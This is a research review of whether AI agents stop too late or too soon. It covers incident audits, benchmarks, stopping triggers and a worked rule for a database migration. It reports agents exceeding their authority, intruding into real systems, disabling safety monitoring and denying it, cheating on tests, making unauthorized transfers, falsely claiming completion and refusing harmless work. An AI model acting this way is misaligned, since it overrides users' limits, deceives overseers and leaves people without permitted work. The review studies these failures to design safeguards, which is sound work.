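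Finally, people need a safe way to stop. In the investment experiment, selling was instant and free, and anyone could reverse a sale immediately, so a false stop did almost no harm. A go-around takes skill and fuel and sometimes goes wrong, so forcing one on every unstable approach would produce perfect compliance but might make flying more dangerous. In the database example, the company could therefore block the deletion automatically on weaker evidence than it would need to halt automatically during draining.

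## Do AI agents continue too long or stop too soon?

AI agents both continue tasks they should have abandoned, sometimes with serious results, and give up, refuse or announce success too early. Researchers have measured the first error far more often than the second. There is very little evidence on whether either error gets worse as an agent nears its goal.

### What the incident reports record

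Besides modeling how agents exceed their approved limits, Bouke audited 22 incidents that took place or came to light between January 2025 and September 2026. In 20 of them, an agent's actions had an effect outside those limits. The other two were experiments whose effects stayed inside a test environment. Twelve of the 22 happened during evaluations and only one in ordinary use.

In 13 incidents, the report states that the agent continued instead of stopping or escalating. Five reports don't mention stopping. The other four describe different outcomes. Google's Gemini stopped each of its three intrusions once it recognized that the target was real, and an Anthropic research model stopped attacking a computer when it found that the computer was unrelated to its exercise. A second Anthropic model tried to abort, but the command failed. In a test, a third escalated to regulators and the media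 without permission.

We can't use these counts to estimate how often agents continue when they should stop, because an agent that stops in time rarely causes an incident. We also don't know how many of the 13 agents could have stopped in an orderly way, since only one of the 22 reports says whether the agent had a mechanism for doing so. A second reader, who had not seen the first answers, agreed with them on stopping in 77% of cases.

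The agent continued in four of the six incidents where it could not complete the task within its limits. For one of those four, however, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a faulty prompt had led its agent to treat a solvable task as unsolvable. In nine other incidents, it is unclear from the reports whether the task was possible.

The largest case began in an OpenAI evaluation in 2026. Agents set up an unsanctioned message board, and about 1,200 of them used it. About 700 agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI blamed impossible tasks, the models' persistence over long tasks, and the messages the agents sent one another.

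Bouke uses OpenAI's figures to estimate how much more likely the agents were to discuss a task that no model had ever solved than one that a model had solved. The evaluation had 898 tasks, of which 198 had never been solved, and 93% of the tasks on the message board came from those 198. If the agents discussed 100 tasks, they discussed 93 of the 198 unsolved tasks (47%) and seven of the other 700 (1%). An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed, and this ratio doesn't depend on how many tasks the agents discussed. Because the published percentages are rounded, the ratio could be anywhere from about 44 to 51.

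This ratio is calculated per task, not per attempt. An agent may finish an easy task in a few steps but work on an unsolved one until its budget runs out, which gives it many more chances to post. If agents made ten times as many attempts at each unsolved task, the ratio per attempt would be about five. The ratio also measures discussion on the board, not intrusions. It can't distinguish impossible tasks from difficult ones either, since a task that no model has solved may still have a solution.

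The companies have since reported more cases. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described actions its Claude models had taken on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

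The same month, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that two OpenAI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were just too eager to finish, but said it had no satisfying explanation. One of the agents then falsely denied what it had done, which eagerness to finish doesn't easily explain.

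### Tests with tasks that agents should not finish

Controlled tests also count the runs in which nothing goes wrong, so they can give failure rates. *AgentAbstain* uses 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. The agent should go ahead in one version but not in the other, because of a problem such as conflicting evidence or a missing tool. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The table shows results for three of the 17 models.

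| Model | Went ahead when it should | Held back when it should | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The top two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, have almost the same overall score, but Gemini more often continues when it shouldn't and Claude more often fails to act when it should. A company choosing between them for the database migration would need to know which error would do more harm.

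The models were no more careful when a mistake would change something in the world than when it would only produce a wrong report. In one task, the user asked an agent to cancel a flight and book another, but gave contradictory instructions for the new booking. Seven models canceled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. Some of these failures come from overlooking a warning, but where the warning appeared only during the task, the agent had already received it in 74% of the failures and went ahead anyway.

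Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made tasks impossible by removing the tools that several models had all used to solve them. Their method, FeasiGen, produced 1,036 tasks, and human checkers confirmed that about 95% of a sample of 283 were impossible. Nine models then judged, before starting, whether they could do each task. The rate of false continues, in which a model judged an impossible task to be doable, ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model.

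The rate was much lower, between 2.6% and 19.6%, when one model planned the task and another carried it out. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner detects a missing tool sooner because it has to list the tools it needs.

It is less clear what the false continues led to. Cheng and colleagues describe them as wasted work that ends in failure. But they also count the impossible tasks that each model answered correctly, perhaps from memory, and these counts match the numbers of false continues. On one set of 445 tasks, for example, both figures for GPT-5.5 are 106. The rates are therefore better evidence of how well the models judge what they can do than of harm.

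*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 889 questions that have no proper answer. Each question requires a chain of two to five steps, one of which can't be completed. For example, a question might ask for the birthplace of the husband of someone who never married. The models could search up to eight times, and nobody told them they could decline to answer.

The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, stopped for the right reason on 42.9% of the questions. GPT-5.4 answered 72.7% of the questions as if nothing were wrong, while Qwen3.6-27B used up its searches without answering on 54.8%. When models declined to answer, they nearly always gave the right reason. Of the runs in which a model had found or stated enough evidence to stop, between 11.6% and 57.9% went on searching, depending on the model.

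Newer models do better on some tests of this kind. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests whether agents in a company check that they are authorized before they act. When they weren't authorized, GPT-6 Astra acted harmfully before it had enough evidence in 7.2% of runs, compared with 32.8% across all models. But in *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined to answer only 3.2% of unanswerable questions, even when the search tool refused to return results. Three other models, including the much smaller Qwen3-8B, declined 83.7% on average. So a model that checks company policy carefully may still ignore a tool's refusal, and a company can't assume that a newer model will stop when it should.

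### Exceeding authority on tasks that can be done

An agent may exceed its authority even when it could finish the task without doing so. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had done something its user hadn't authorized. Every task could be completed within the agent's authority. They tested four models in three harnesses, at low and high reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs.

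The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort. Most of the agents that exceeded their authority also finished the job, so a company that checked only for completion would have missed the problem. The overall rate was nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high reasoning effort (19.1%).

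Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from known failures and added pressures likely to cause more, so their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep on one is too strong. The rate for ordinary errands could be much lower. An agent can also exceed its authority without continuing too long. If it deletes emails when asked only to suggest deletions, it has misread its instructions, and a rule about when to stop may not prevent that.

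Pressure to finish can make agents break rules more often. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave four models three tasks that could be completed only by breaking a documented rule. In one, the agent had to shrink a store of records below a size limit. After it deleted everything it was allowed to delete, the store was still too large, and only records under a legal hold were left.

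In half of the unsupervised runs, Lee and colleagues added an instruction to see the task through. If the agent tried to stop with the goal unmet, the harness prompted it to continue, up to six times. Violations rose from 56 of 192 runs (29.2%) without these measures to 112 of 192 (58.3%) with them. The one commercial model's violation rate rose from zero to 27.1%.

This is good evidence that a harness can cause false continues, because nothing else changed between the two conditions. It also makes the rates harder to attribute to the models, because the software may have sent some of the agents that broke a rule back to work after they tried to stop.

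### Stopping too soon

An agent that refused every task would have a false-continue rate of zero on FeasiGen. *HopRefusalBench* contains only unanswerable questions, so it can't show whether an agent also gives up on answerable ones. A developer who trained a model only to do well on tests like these could easily end up with one that stops on every task.

*AgentAbstain* includes tasks that should go ahead, and the models failed 19.4% of them on average. The rate of false stops is at most that high, because the figure also counts agents that tried to act but couldn't complete the necessary steps. On the versions where the models should have held back, they failed to do so properly about 40% of the time, so false continues look twice as common as false stops.

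But the 40% includes three kinds of failure. In 19.7% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent went ahead. In 2.6%, it took the action and then claimed to have held back. In the other 17.8%, it did not take the action but failed to tell the user that anything was wrong. That is a poor way to stop, since an engineer would find a stalled migration in the morning with no explanation, but it is not a case of continuing too long. The models therefore wrongly went ahead in about 22% of these runs, not far above the upper limit of 19.4% for false stops. The two error rates may be much closer than the headline figures suggest.

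Agents also stop early when they lose track of how much they have done. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect a set number of valid items or complete a set number of work units, and a separate program checked the count. The agents repeated work, submitted duplicates and reported that they had finished when they hadn't. When a harness kept a list of outstanding work, they succeeded on 25% to 50% of tasks in settings where they had completed none with a standard harness. So at least part of the problem was poor record-keeping, which developers can fix without making the agent more persistent.

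An agent that falsely reports completion can leave people worse off than one that openly gives up. In the database example, the company can continue the next night if the agent admits that it copied only 90% of the records, but someone may delete the old copy if the agent reports success.

Needless questions are harder to count, and Zhang and colleagues didn't score whether each question in their study was necessary. Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs overall, but the rate was 45.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 8.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Agents went out of bounds in 14.0% of runs with a question and 21.6% of runs without one. Asking may have prevented some violations, or more cautious agents may both ask more and overstep less. The simulated user answered every question and never tired of them, so the study leaves out the main drawback of asking too often, which is that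 real users get tired of it.

Some agents refuse harmless work. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) reran classic psychology experiments on language models, including one in which the model had to divide points between members of two groups with meaningless labels. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B refused so often that Bose treats refusal as the main result. A one-sentence personality description sharply reduced the refusals, whether it described the model as agreeable or disagreeable. A refusal that depends on such a detail is unlikely to reflect a careful judgment about the task.

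Researchers score tests in a way that hides many other false stops. Bouke also audited 102 evaluations of agents and found that 79 did not separate running out of budget from failure. Suppose one agent repeats a useless command until it reaches its limit, another is making good progress when it reaches its limit, and a third gives up at the second step. An evaluation may record all three as failures, although the first should have stopped earlier and the other two should have continued. Only 26 of the evaluations recorded safe stopping as a full, separate outcome, and 58 did not record it at all.

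### Does either error grow near the end?

The tests so far measure general persistence, a tendency to keep going regardless of how much of the task is done. An agent would have summit fever only if it continued at 90% complete in circumstances where it would have stopped at 10%, so an agent could be very persistent without having it.

*HopRefusalBench* comes closest to testing whether agents become more committed as they go along, because the flaw in a question may come at the start, middle or end of the chain. All ten models did best when the flaw came last, the opposite of what we would expect if commitment grew. Qwen3.5-397B stopped correctly on 55.4% of questions with the flaw at the end, compared with 31.2% when it was in the middle and 29.6% when it came first.

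This counts only weakly against summit fever. The model reads the whole question before it begins, and a flaw in the last step may be easier to notice because it is in what the question asks for. The mix of questions matters less, because false premises, which the models found easiest, make up 59% of both the questions with a late flaw and those with a middle one. *AgentAbstain* likewise found no consistent difference between warnings visible before the task began and warnings that appeared during it, but a warning during a task may come long before the end.

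Other researchers have looked for a sunk-cost effect in language models, with mixed results. Bose uses a human baseline in which people continue a project about 35 percentage points more often if they have already spent money on it. Bose found almost no such effect in gpt-oss-120B, in either textbook stories or newly invented ones. This result covers only one model, but Bose cites a study of eight others that found weak or negligible effects.

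Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini a business exercise in which people tend to put more money into a failing division if they chose it themselves. The model instead gave the failing division less of the $20 million available when it had made the earlier choice itself, an average of $4.65 million, compared with $5.18 million when a predecessor had made it.

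The results changed when Barkett and colleagues added social pressure. Two copies of the model deciding as equals backed the earlier choice in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one was in charge and the other only advised. In another version, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for two decades, and it gave that division 69% of the money on average. This resembles Kayes's idea that people cling to a goal that has become part of their identity. But the executive also owned stock options tied to the division, so favoring it may have been sensible for that character.

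Models may recognize a question about sunk costs and give the textbook answer, so their behavior during a task is better evidence than their answers. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had agents answer questions by searching collections of invented documents. Before each agent started, the researchers filled its record with ten searches that either followed a dead end or covered unrelated documents. They checked whether the agent switched to a productive line of search.

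Eight of nine models switched less often after the dead end than after the unrelated searches. For seven of them, the difference was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, switched in 87% of runs after the unrelated searches and 23.5% after the dead end. The two records had the same structure and about the same length.

This may not be a sunk-cost effect in the human sense, however. The models switched about as often when the researchers described the earlier work as another assistant's, so self-justification is an unlikely cause. The models may simply have continued the pattern of the earlier work. Xiao and Yu also tried to steer agents into doing the dead-end work themselves. Many of those runs ended before the agent got a normal page of results, but the agents that got one generally switched.

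All of this work varies past effort rather than closeness to the goal. An agent ten steps into a dead end has done a lot of work but is no nearer the answer. In people, Conlon and Garland found that completion can have a strong effect even when spending has little. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) gave several models a task that measures how strongly people stick with a goal. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as persistent as people, while other models were far more or far less persistent. This result describes the models' overall persistence and doesn't show whether it increases as they progress.

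The effect of a shrinking budget is just as uncertain. In 90 of the 102 evaluations that Bouke audited, it is unclear whether the agent was told its budget. As future work, Bouke proposes running the same tasks with the budget hidden and with it disclosed. Until someone runs that test, a company can't tell whether its agents become reckless as they run out of attempts.

Agents might also behave worse late in a task for reasons unrelated to the goal. Bouke cites *The Missing Boundary*, a 2026 study in which agents exceeded their authority in 87% of runs when a shortened version of the conversation left out the limits on that authority. Because harnesses shorten only long conversations, this failure would tend to come late, regardless of how close the agent was to finishing.

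No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI agents take more risk because they are close to finishing. So for now, the case for special care near the end is that the last steps can be irreversible and reserves may be low.

In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could let agents complete 36 steps of a database migration and then show them that some records are missing. Half the agents would learn at the start that the job has 40 steps, and half that it has 360. Both groups would have done the same amount of work, so only the distance to the goal would differ. The loss would have to be serious enough to make stopping right in both cases, since an agent with four steps left can reasonably accept more risk per step than one with 324. Some runs should also have no records missing, to show whether agents near the end become more likely to stop for no good reason.

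## What should trigger a stop, and what should the agent do then?

A company can't rely on its agents to notice when they should stop, so it has to choose the triggers beforehand. Every kind of trigger misses some dangers and stops some runs that were going well. The right response also depends on when the trigger fires, as in the database migration.

### Seven kinds of trigger

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
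|---|---|---|---|
| Time or budget used | Runs that go on too long, whatever the reason | Harm done early | Runs that were about to succeed |
| Repeated failure | Broken tools and impossible steps | Harmful actions that work | Faults that one more attempt would have cleared |
| Lack of progress | Loops and repeated work | Steady progress toward the wrong result | Slow but healthy steps, such as copying a very large table |
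| Predicted failure | Runs that resemble earlier failures | New kinds of failure, and confident mistakes | Unusual runs that would have succeeded |
| A boundary reached | Attempts to use forbidden files, networks or accounts | Harm within the agent's permissions | Harmless attempts to cross the boundary |
| A changed assumption | Plans that no longer fit the facts | Assumptions that nobody wrote down | Changes that don't matter |
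| An irreversible step next | Mistakes that are about to become permanent | Harm that builds up through reversible steps | A delay before each such step |

A stop triggered by a count of failures comes too late for an agent that breaks a rule at the first obstacle. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three Claude models coding tasks with a wrong test, which the models could pass only by cheating. Half of the 55 cheats happened by the fourth turn, and in 16 cases the agent cheated in its first version of the code, before running any test. The number of failed tests in a row was no better than chance at distinguishing cheating runs from the others.

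A trigger for forbidden files would have missed these cheats too, because the agents wrote the expected answer into the file they were supposed to edit. None of them left an edited test or tampered with the software that ran the tests. A network boundary would have stopped five of the 202 honest runs, because the agent tried to go online in those five.

Agents are poor at noticing some changed assumptions. Across the 17 models in *AgentAbstain*, both versions of a task were handled correctly in 67% of pairs when the problem was a missing tool, but in only 28% when it was conflicting evidence. It is safer to write assumptions as facts that software can check, such as the amount of free disk space on the new machine.

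The trigger for irreversible steps should also not depend on the agent's judgment. In *AgentAbstain*, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorized $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. Three models tried to send $5 million, and only the simulated account's low balance stopped them. Checking such actions need not cause many delays. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude judged only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls to be irreversible. About half of the calls were for software engineering, so other kinds of work may need more checks.

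### Predicting failure with AgentStop

In *AGENTSTOP*, Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) built a small program that ends runs that look likely to fail, to save energy when people run agents on their own laptops. In their coding test, a failed run used about 3 watt-hours, twice as much as a successful one.

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and low probabilities can signal uncertainty. AgentStop records the ten lowest probabilities from each step, the length of the output, and how much text the agent repeated from the previous step. Decision trees trained on earlier runs with known outcomes use these figures to estimate the chance of success. AgentStop ends the run if the estimate is below a threshold. The researchers trained a separate predictor for each agent, kind of task and step, and each predictor makes only one check.

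The coding agent fixed 94 of 500 software bugs. Given one run that would succeed and one that would fail, AgentStop ranked them correctly about 60% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A predictor this weak can still save energy when four fifths of runs fail. Checking after the fifth step could have cut wasted energy by 18% to 19% while losing fewer than 5% of the successes (at most four). Savings were somewhat larger on two sets of web questions, but the predictor did no better than guessing when a much smaller model answered them.

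If AgentStop ends a run that would have succeeded, Pham and colleagues count the energy spent on that run as wasted. With some thresholds, stopping more runs therefore increased the waste. They calculated the savings by trying many thresholds on recorded runs. A company has to choose its threshold before the run, so it may save less.

Simply lowering the step limit would also have helped. The coding agent could take up to 100 steps, but none of its runs succeeded after step 60, so a limit of 60 would have lost no successes. The researchers learned this only afterward, and the best limit for another agent could be quite different.

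AgentStop predicts whether a run will fail, not whether it will cause harm. It might be useful for ending a hopeless attempt to copy records, but it is a poor safeguard for the deletion because an agent can be confident and wrong. The researchers could stop coding runs on such weak evidence because ending one at step five leaves nothing worse than an unfinished program.

### Pause, abort, escalate or finish

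Pausing is the best response when the situation is stable and waiting does little harm. The agent can pause until morning during the first copy. It can also pause before the deletion, because keeping the old copy for another day only takes up storage.

During draining, waiting does harm, so the agent should abort by reopening the old database. This is safe only if someone has tested the rollback. The company should rehearse and time it, then check again shortly before draining begins that it still works.

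Escalation makes sense when someone else knows more or has the authority to decide. If the old database has two addresses for a customer, an employee may know which is current. But sending a question doesn't make the system safe, so the agent may also need to pause or abort, and it needs a default action in case nobody answers.

Sometimes the agent should finish the current operation before stopping. Suppose it is moving five applications to a new database and has switched three of them. Stopping there would leave some staff working in the new database and others unable to save anything, so the agent should switch the other two and then stop. The rule has to specify the operation and its endpoint, because an agent told only to "finish first" could apply that to the whole migration.

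Stopping can be risky too, as aborting a landing can be for pilots. Killing a program can leave records locked or a payment recorded in one account but not the other. Agents also sometimes stop without telling anyone, as Kimi K2.5 did in 37.6% of the *AgentAbstain* runs that required restraint.

A stopping rule should name the response as well as the trigger. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave Claude Fable 5.1 impossible repair tasks under two sets of instructions, with the same options to stop or escalate. It escalated in all six runs when detailed instructions marked the tests as off limits, but in none of seven when shorter instructions told it to stop if it found a flawed test. It didn't edit a protected test in any run, but these few runs suggest that wording can affect whether an agent reports the problem to a person.

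Agents in ordinary use already ask questions fairly often. Anthropic found that its coding agent Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, although experienced users were also more likely to let the agent act without approving each step.

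Claude most often stopped to offer users a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It stopped to ask for missing passwords or access in 12% of cases, and to get approval before acting in only 11%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction (32% of interruptions), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The sessions were interactive, so the findings may not apply to an agent working unattended overnight.

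### Does a way out reduce cheating?

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested what happens when an agent has an easy way to stop. It changed the tests in coding tasks to contradict the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

In the harder set of tasks, agents repaired real software and could submit their work up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. The researchers had already told them to stop if they found a flawed test, but had given them no way to end the cycle of submissions. They then told agents that if they found an error in a task, they should submit a short phrase flagging it for a human, and doing so ended the run immediately. The cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5, from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, and by much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on ordinary tasks fell only a little.

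Extra stopping may not explain the whole drop, because the new instruction mentioned a human, which could have discouraged cheating by itself. When Ghosh told Claude Sonnet 5.5 that a person would review its work, it cheated on 6 of 60 tasks instead of 22, although it had no new way to stop.

The instruction also made it clearer that a task could be wrong. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested seven models on tasks with contradictory tests, and five cheated in 65% to 100% of runs. After the researchers added one sentence giving the specification priority over the tests, no model cheated in any of 280 runs. Zhong and colleagues had already given their agents a similar instruction, so clarification probably explains less of their result.

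Ending the run also removes later chances to cheat. This probably accounts for little of the effect, because allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate only from 33% to 38%. Bouke points out that ImpossibleBench did not record flagging as a separate outcome, so we don't know how many cheats the agents replaced with a flag.

The exact rates are also uncertain because *ImpossibleBench*'s changes broke some of the test files, for example by preventing them from compiling. An agent that repaired such a file and passed would have counted as a cheat. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) leaves out 66 of 348 tasks of the type behind the 54% figure because of these broken files.

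Nobody seems to have repeated the same comparison with newer models. The closest later test is *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026), which tested eight models on nine programming problems whose official checkers had real defects. Each row of the table covers 360 runs.

| What the agent had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither measure | 23.6% |
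| A tool for reporting defects | 15.0% |
| A written policy against cheating | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

The tool alone reduced cheating by about a third, far less than the drop for GPT-5 in *ImpossibleBench*, and the policy alone reduced it more than the tool did. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more often with only the tool than with neither measure. The prompt also told agents that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so this advice may explain part of the tool's effect. Agents solved about as many problems with both measures as with neither, which suggests that they weren't just giving up. The results come from only nine problems, but they support giving agents both a reporting tool and an explicit rule.

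Giving agents a way out may not help if the system rewards them for continuing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested agents that could report a faulty test instead of cheating. When working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

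### False alarms and thresholds

Whether a trigger is worth having depends on its accuracy, how common the danger is, and how much a false stop costs. Suppose an alarm sounds on 80% of nights when the new database is missing records and on 5% of other nights. With the values used earlier, a correct stop just before the deletion saves the company 1,095 and a false one costs 5. During draining, a correct stop saves 800 and a false one costs 300, assuming no later check would find the fault.

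| Over 100 nights | Records missing on 1 night in 10 | Records missing on 1 night in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 8 | 0.8 |
| False alarms | 4.5 | 4.95 |
| Net gain from stopping before the deletion | 8,738 | 851 |
| Net gain from stopping during draining | 5,050 | −845 |

If records are missing on only one night in 100, about 86% of the alarms are false. An alarm should still block the deletion, but halting automatically during draining would do more harm than good, so the agent should run a more accurate check instead. The table doesn't include the effect of frequent false alarms on the people who handle them.

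A similar calculation can set how many failures in a row should trigger a stop. Suppose 90% of failed operations have a temporary cause, and each retry clears a temporary fault 70% of the time. After one failure, the chance of a lasting fault is 10%. It rises to 27% after a second failure in a row, 55% after a third and 80% after a fourth. If the company wants the agent to stop once a lasting fault is more likely than not, the agent should stop after the third failure.

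The timing of a check matters too. Comparing the old and new databases while staff are still working would often raise a false alarm, because the old one usually has some changes that haven't yet reached the new one. At the end of draining, neither database is changing, so any unexplained difference is a reason to stop.

### A rule for the database migration

Suppose the company has rehearsed the migration. Draining and comparing the databases took an hour, reopening the old database took 20 minutes, and staff start work at 8 a.m. The company could write this rule:

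- The agent must not begin draining after 5 a.m. If the switchover hasn't begun by 6:30 a.m., the harness reopens the old database.
- If an operation fails three times in a row, with five minutes between attempts, the agent stops trying. Before draining, it pauses. During draining, the harness reopens the old database.
- If the system denies the agent permission, the agent doesn't look for another way. It responds as it would to a third failure.
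- At the end of draining, the harness compares the contents of the two databases. If they differ, or if the comparison can't run, the harness reopens the old database.
- The new database accepts no changes until all five applications have switched to it. If one of them can't switch, the agent moves them all back and the harness reopens the old database.
- The harness blocks the deletion unless the comparison found no differences, a final backup of the old database has worked on a spare machine, and the new database has reported no serious errors. Otherwise, the agent keeps the old copy and ends the job.
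- In the safe state, one database accepts changes and contains all the staff's work, and the company also has the old copy or a tested backup.
- After any stop, the agent sends a handover message to the on-call engineer. It doesn't wait for a reply before returning to the safe state.
- The on-call engineer may restart the copying, but a second attempt at draining must wait for another night. After a failed deletion check, only the manager responsible for customer records may approve the deletion, and not before the next working day.

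The handover message must give the trigger, the time and the database that now accepts changes. It should also describe what the agent expected, found and tried, how to reproduce the problem, and what must change before a restart. Agents can write useful reports of this kind. In the study by Gomez, agents correctly identified the defect in 153 of 154 reports.

The message form should also include a question about whether the agent did anything outside its instructions. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agents disclosed all 55 cheats. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had disclosed none of their 52 without being asked.

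On an ordinary night, the agent starts at 10 p.m. An operation fails at 11:40 because the connection drops, but it works five minutes later and nobody gets a message. Draining begins at 2:30 a.m., the comparison finds no differences at 3:30, and all five applications are using the new database by 3:45. The backup test finishes at 5 a.m. with no serious errors reported, so the harness allows the deletion. The tested backup gives much better protection than the lack of errors, which is weak evidence because hardly anyone has used the new database yet.

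On a bad night, a slow network delays draining until 4:50 a.m. At 6:05, the comparison shows 412 fewer orders in the new database than in the old one. The agent could copy the orders again by 6:20, but it couldn't repeat the comparison before 6:30. The harness reopens the old database, which is accepting changes again by 6:25, and the agent sends its message. Staff start work at 8 a.m. as usual.

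Later that morning, the engineer learns that the 412 records were test orders that a colleague had deliberately left out. The stop delayed the migration by a night, but it was the right decision given the evidence available at 6:05. The engineer adds the test orders to a list of expected differences before the next attempt.

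## Should the rule be stated to the agent or enforced from outside?

The company's rule for the migration assigns some stops to the agent and others to the harness. A rule in the agent's instructions takes a minute to write, and the agent can apply it to events that no program would recognize. But the rule fails if the agent doesn't act on it, or if it isn't in the agent's context when the trigger occurs.

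### A search tool that stops working

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents two-hop questions, which need two separate facts to answer. To find out where a film's director was born, for example, an agent must first learn who directed it. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which held the facts. The agent could take up to eight actions, choosing each time to search the paragraphs, look up a keyword or finish with an answer.

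The researchers then made the search tool fail by returning paragraphs that belonged to other questions. In one setting every search failed, and in another none did. In the rest, the tool either recovered after one, two or three failures, or worked twice and then failed for good. An agent that always gave up at once, or never gave up, would therefore do badly in some settings.

After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the agent, on the copy, whether the result had been useful. This exchange stayed out of the original conversation. Agents called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most of the models also recognized a relevant paragraph when they first found one, so they weren't calling everything useless.

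Yet most of the agents kept searching after judging five results in a row useless. At that point, five of the seven answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and ran out of actions on 282 of them. When the harness made it answer after the fifth useless result, it got 114 right.

The agents might have expected the tool to recover, so the researchers also asked them to estimate their chances. At 595 points, answering immediately was the better choice according to Llama-3.1-8B's own estimates, but the model answered immediately at only 32 of them.

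### Stopping on the evidence or by the clock

The number of correct answers can't show why an agent stopped. If the tool is broken from the start, an agent that always answers at its sixth action gets the same score as one that answers after five useless results. Zhang and colleagues distinguish these agents with a time-matched contrast.

Take two runs that have each produced five results. In one, the agent judged all five useless. In the other, it judged the second result useful and the last three useless. An agent that goes by the clock is equally likely to answer in both, while one that goes by the evidence is more likely to answer in the first. The contrast is

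P(answer | every result so far useless) − P(answer | latest result useless, an earlier one useful)

with both probabilities taken at the same step. It is zero for an agent that follows the clock or a deadline and positive for one that stops because useless results have piled up. A negative value means that the agent tends to answer when it has found something useful earlier, which can be sensible. A simulated agent that perfectly followed a rule to stop after five useless results scored 0.38, not 1, because the contrast also covers earlier steps, where the rule has no effect.

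The table shows the contrast for four open models and their average success across the six settings.

| What the researchers changed | Contrast, lowest to highest | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.11 to −0.02 | 35% |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.32 to +0.01 | 36% |
| Permission, plus the eight-action budget and a countdown | −0.20 to 0.00 | 42% |
| Permission, plus the five-result rule in words | −0.31 to +0.09 | 36% |
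| Permission, budget and a price for each search | −0.19 to +0.09 | 42% |
| A running count of useless results | −0.24 to −0.14 | 35% (three models) |
| The harness enforces the five-result rule | +0.33 to +0.37 | 40% |
| Stated budget and enforced rule together | +0.19 to +0.27 | 44% |

The harness enforced the rule by removing every action except answering once the agent had judged five results in a row useless. Enforcement makes a positive contrast almost automatic, so the rise in success for every model is more informative. When the same rule was only stated in words, two models partly followed it and the other two answered early regardless of what they had found. The running count didn't make agents stop based on the evidence either, so losing count was not the main problem. Similarly, reminders made no significant difference to investors in the experiment on automatic selling orders.

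Stating the budget raised average success slightly more than enforcement did. But when the researchers doubled the budget to 16 actions and the tool never worked, stating the budget led the three smaller models to typically answer at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made about twice as many calls, with no gain in success. With the enforced rule, the typical answer came at the same action as before. Waiting for the deadline does no harm if extra searches have no downside, but if each attempt carries some risk of going out of bounds, as in Bouke's model, a longer deadline means more risk.

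Giving a stronger model more information sometimes worked better than enforcing the rule. On 200 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 52% of the time without help, 56% when told the rule, 61% when the rule was enforced and 66% when told the price of each search. When told the price, it answered almost every question, whatever the evidence. The comparison somewhat favors telling it the price, because the researchers ran that test after fixing a formatting problem that had affected the earlier runs.

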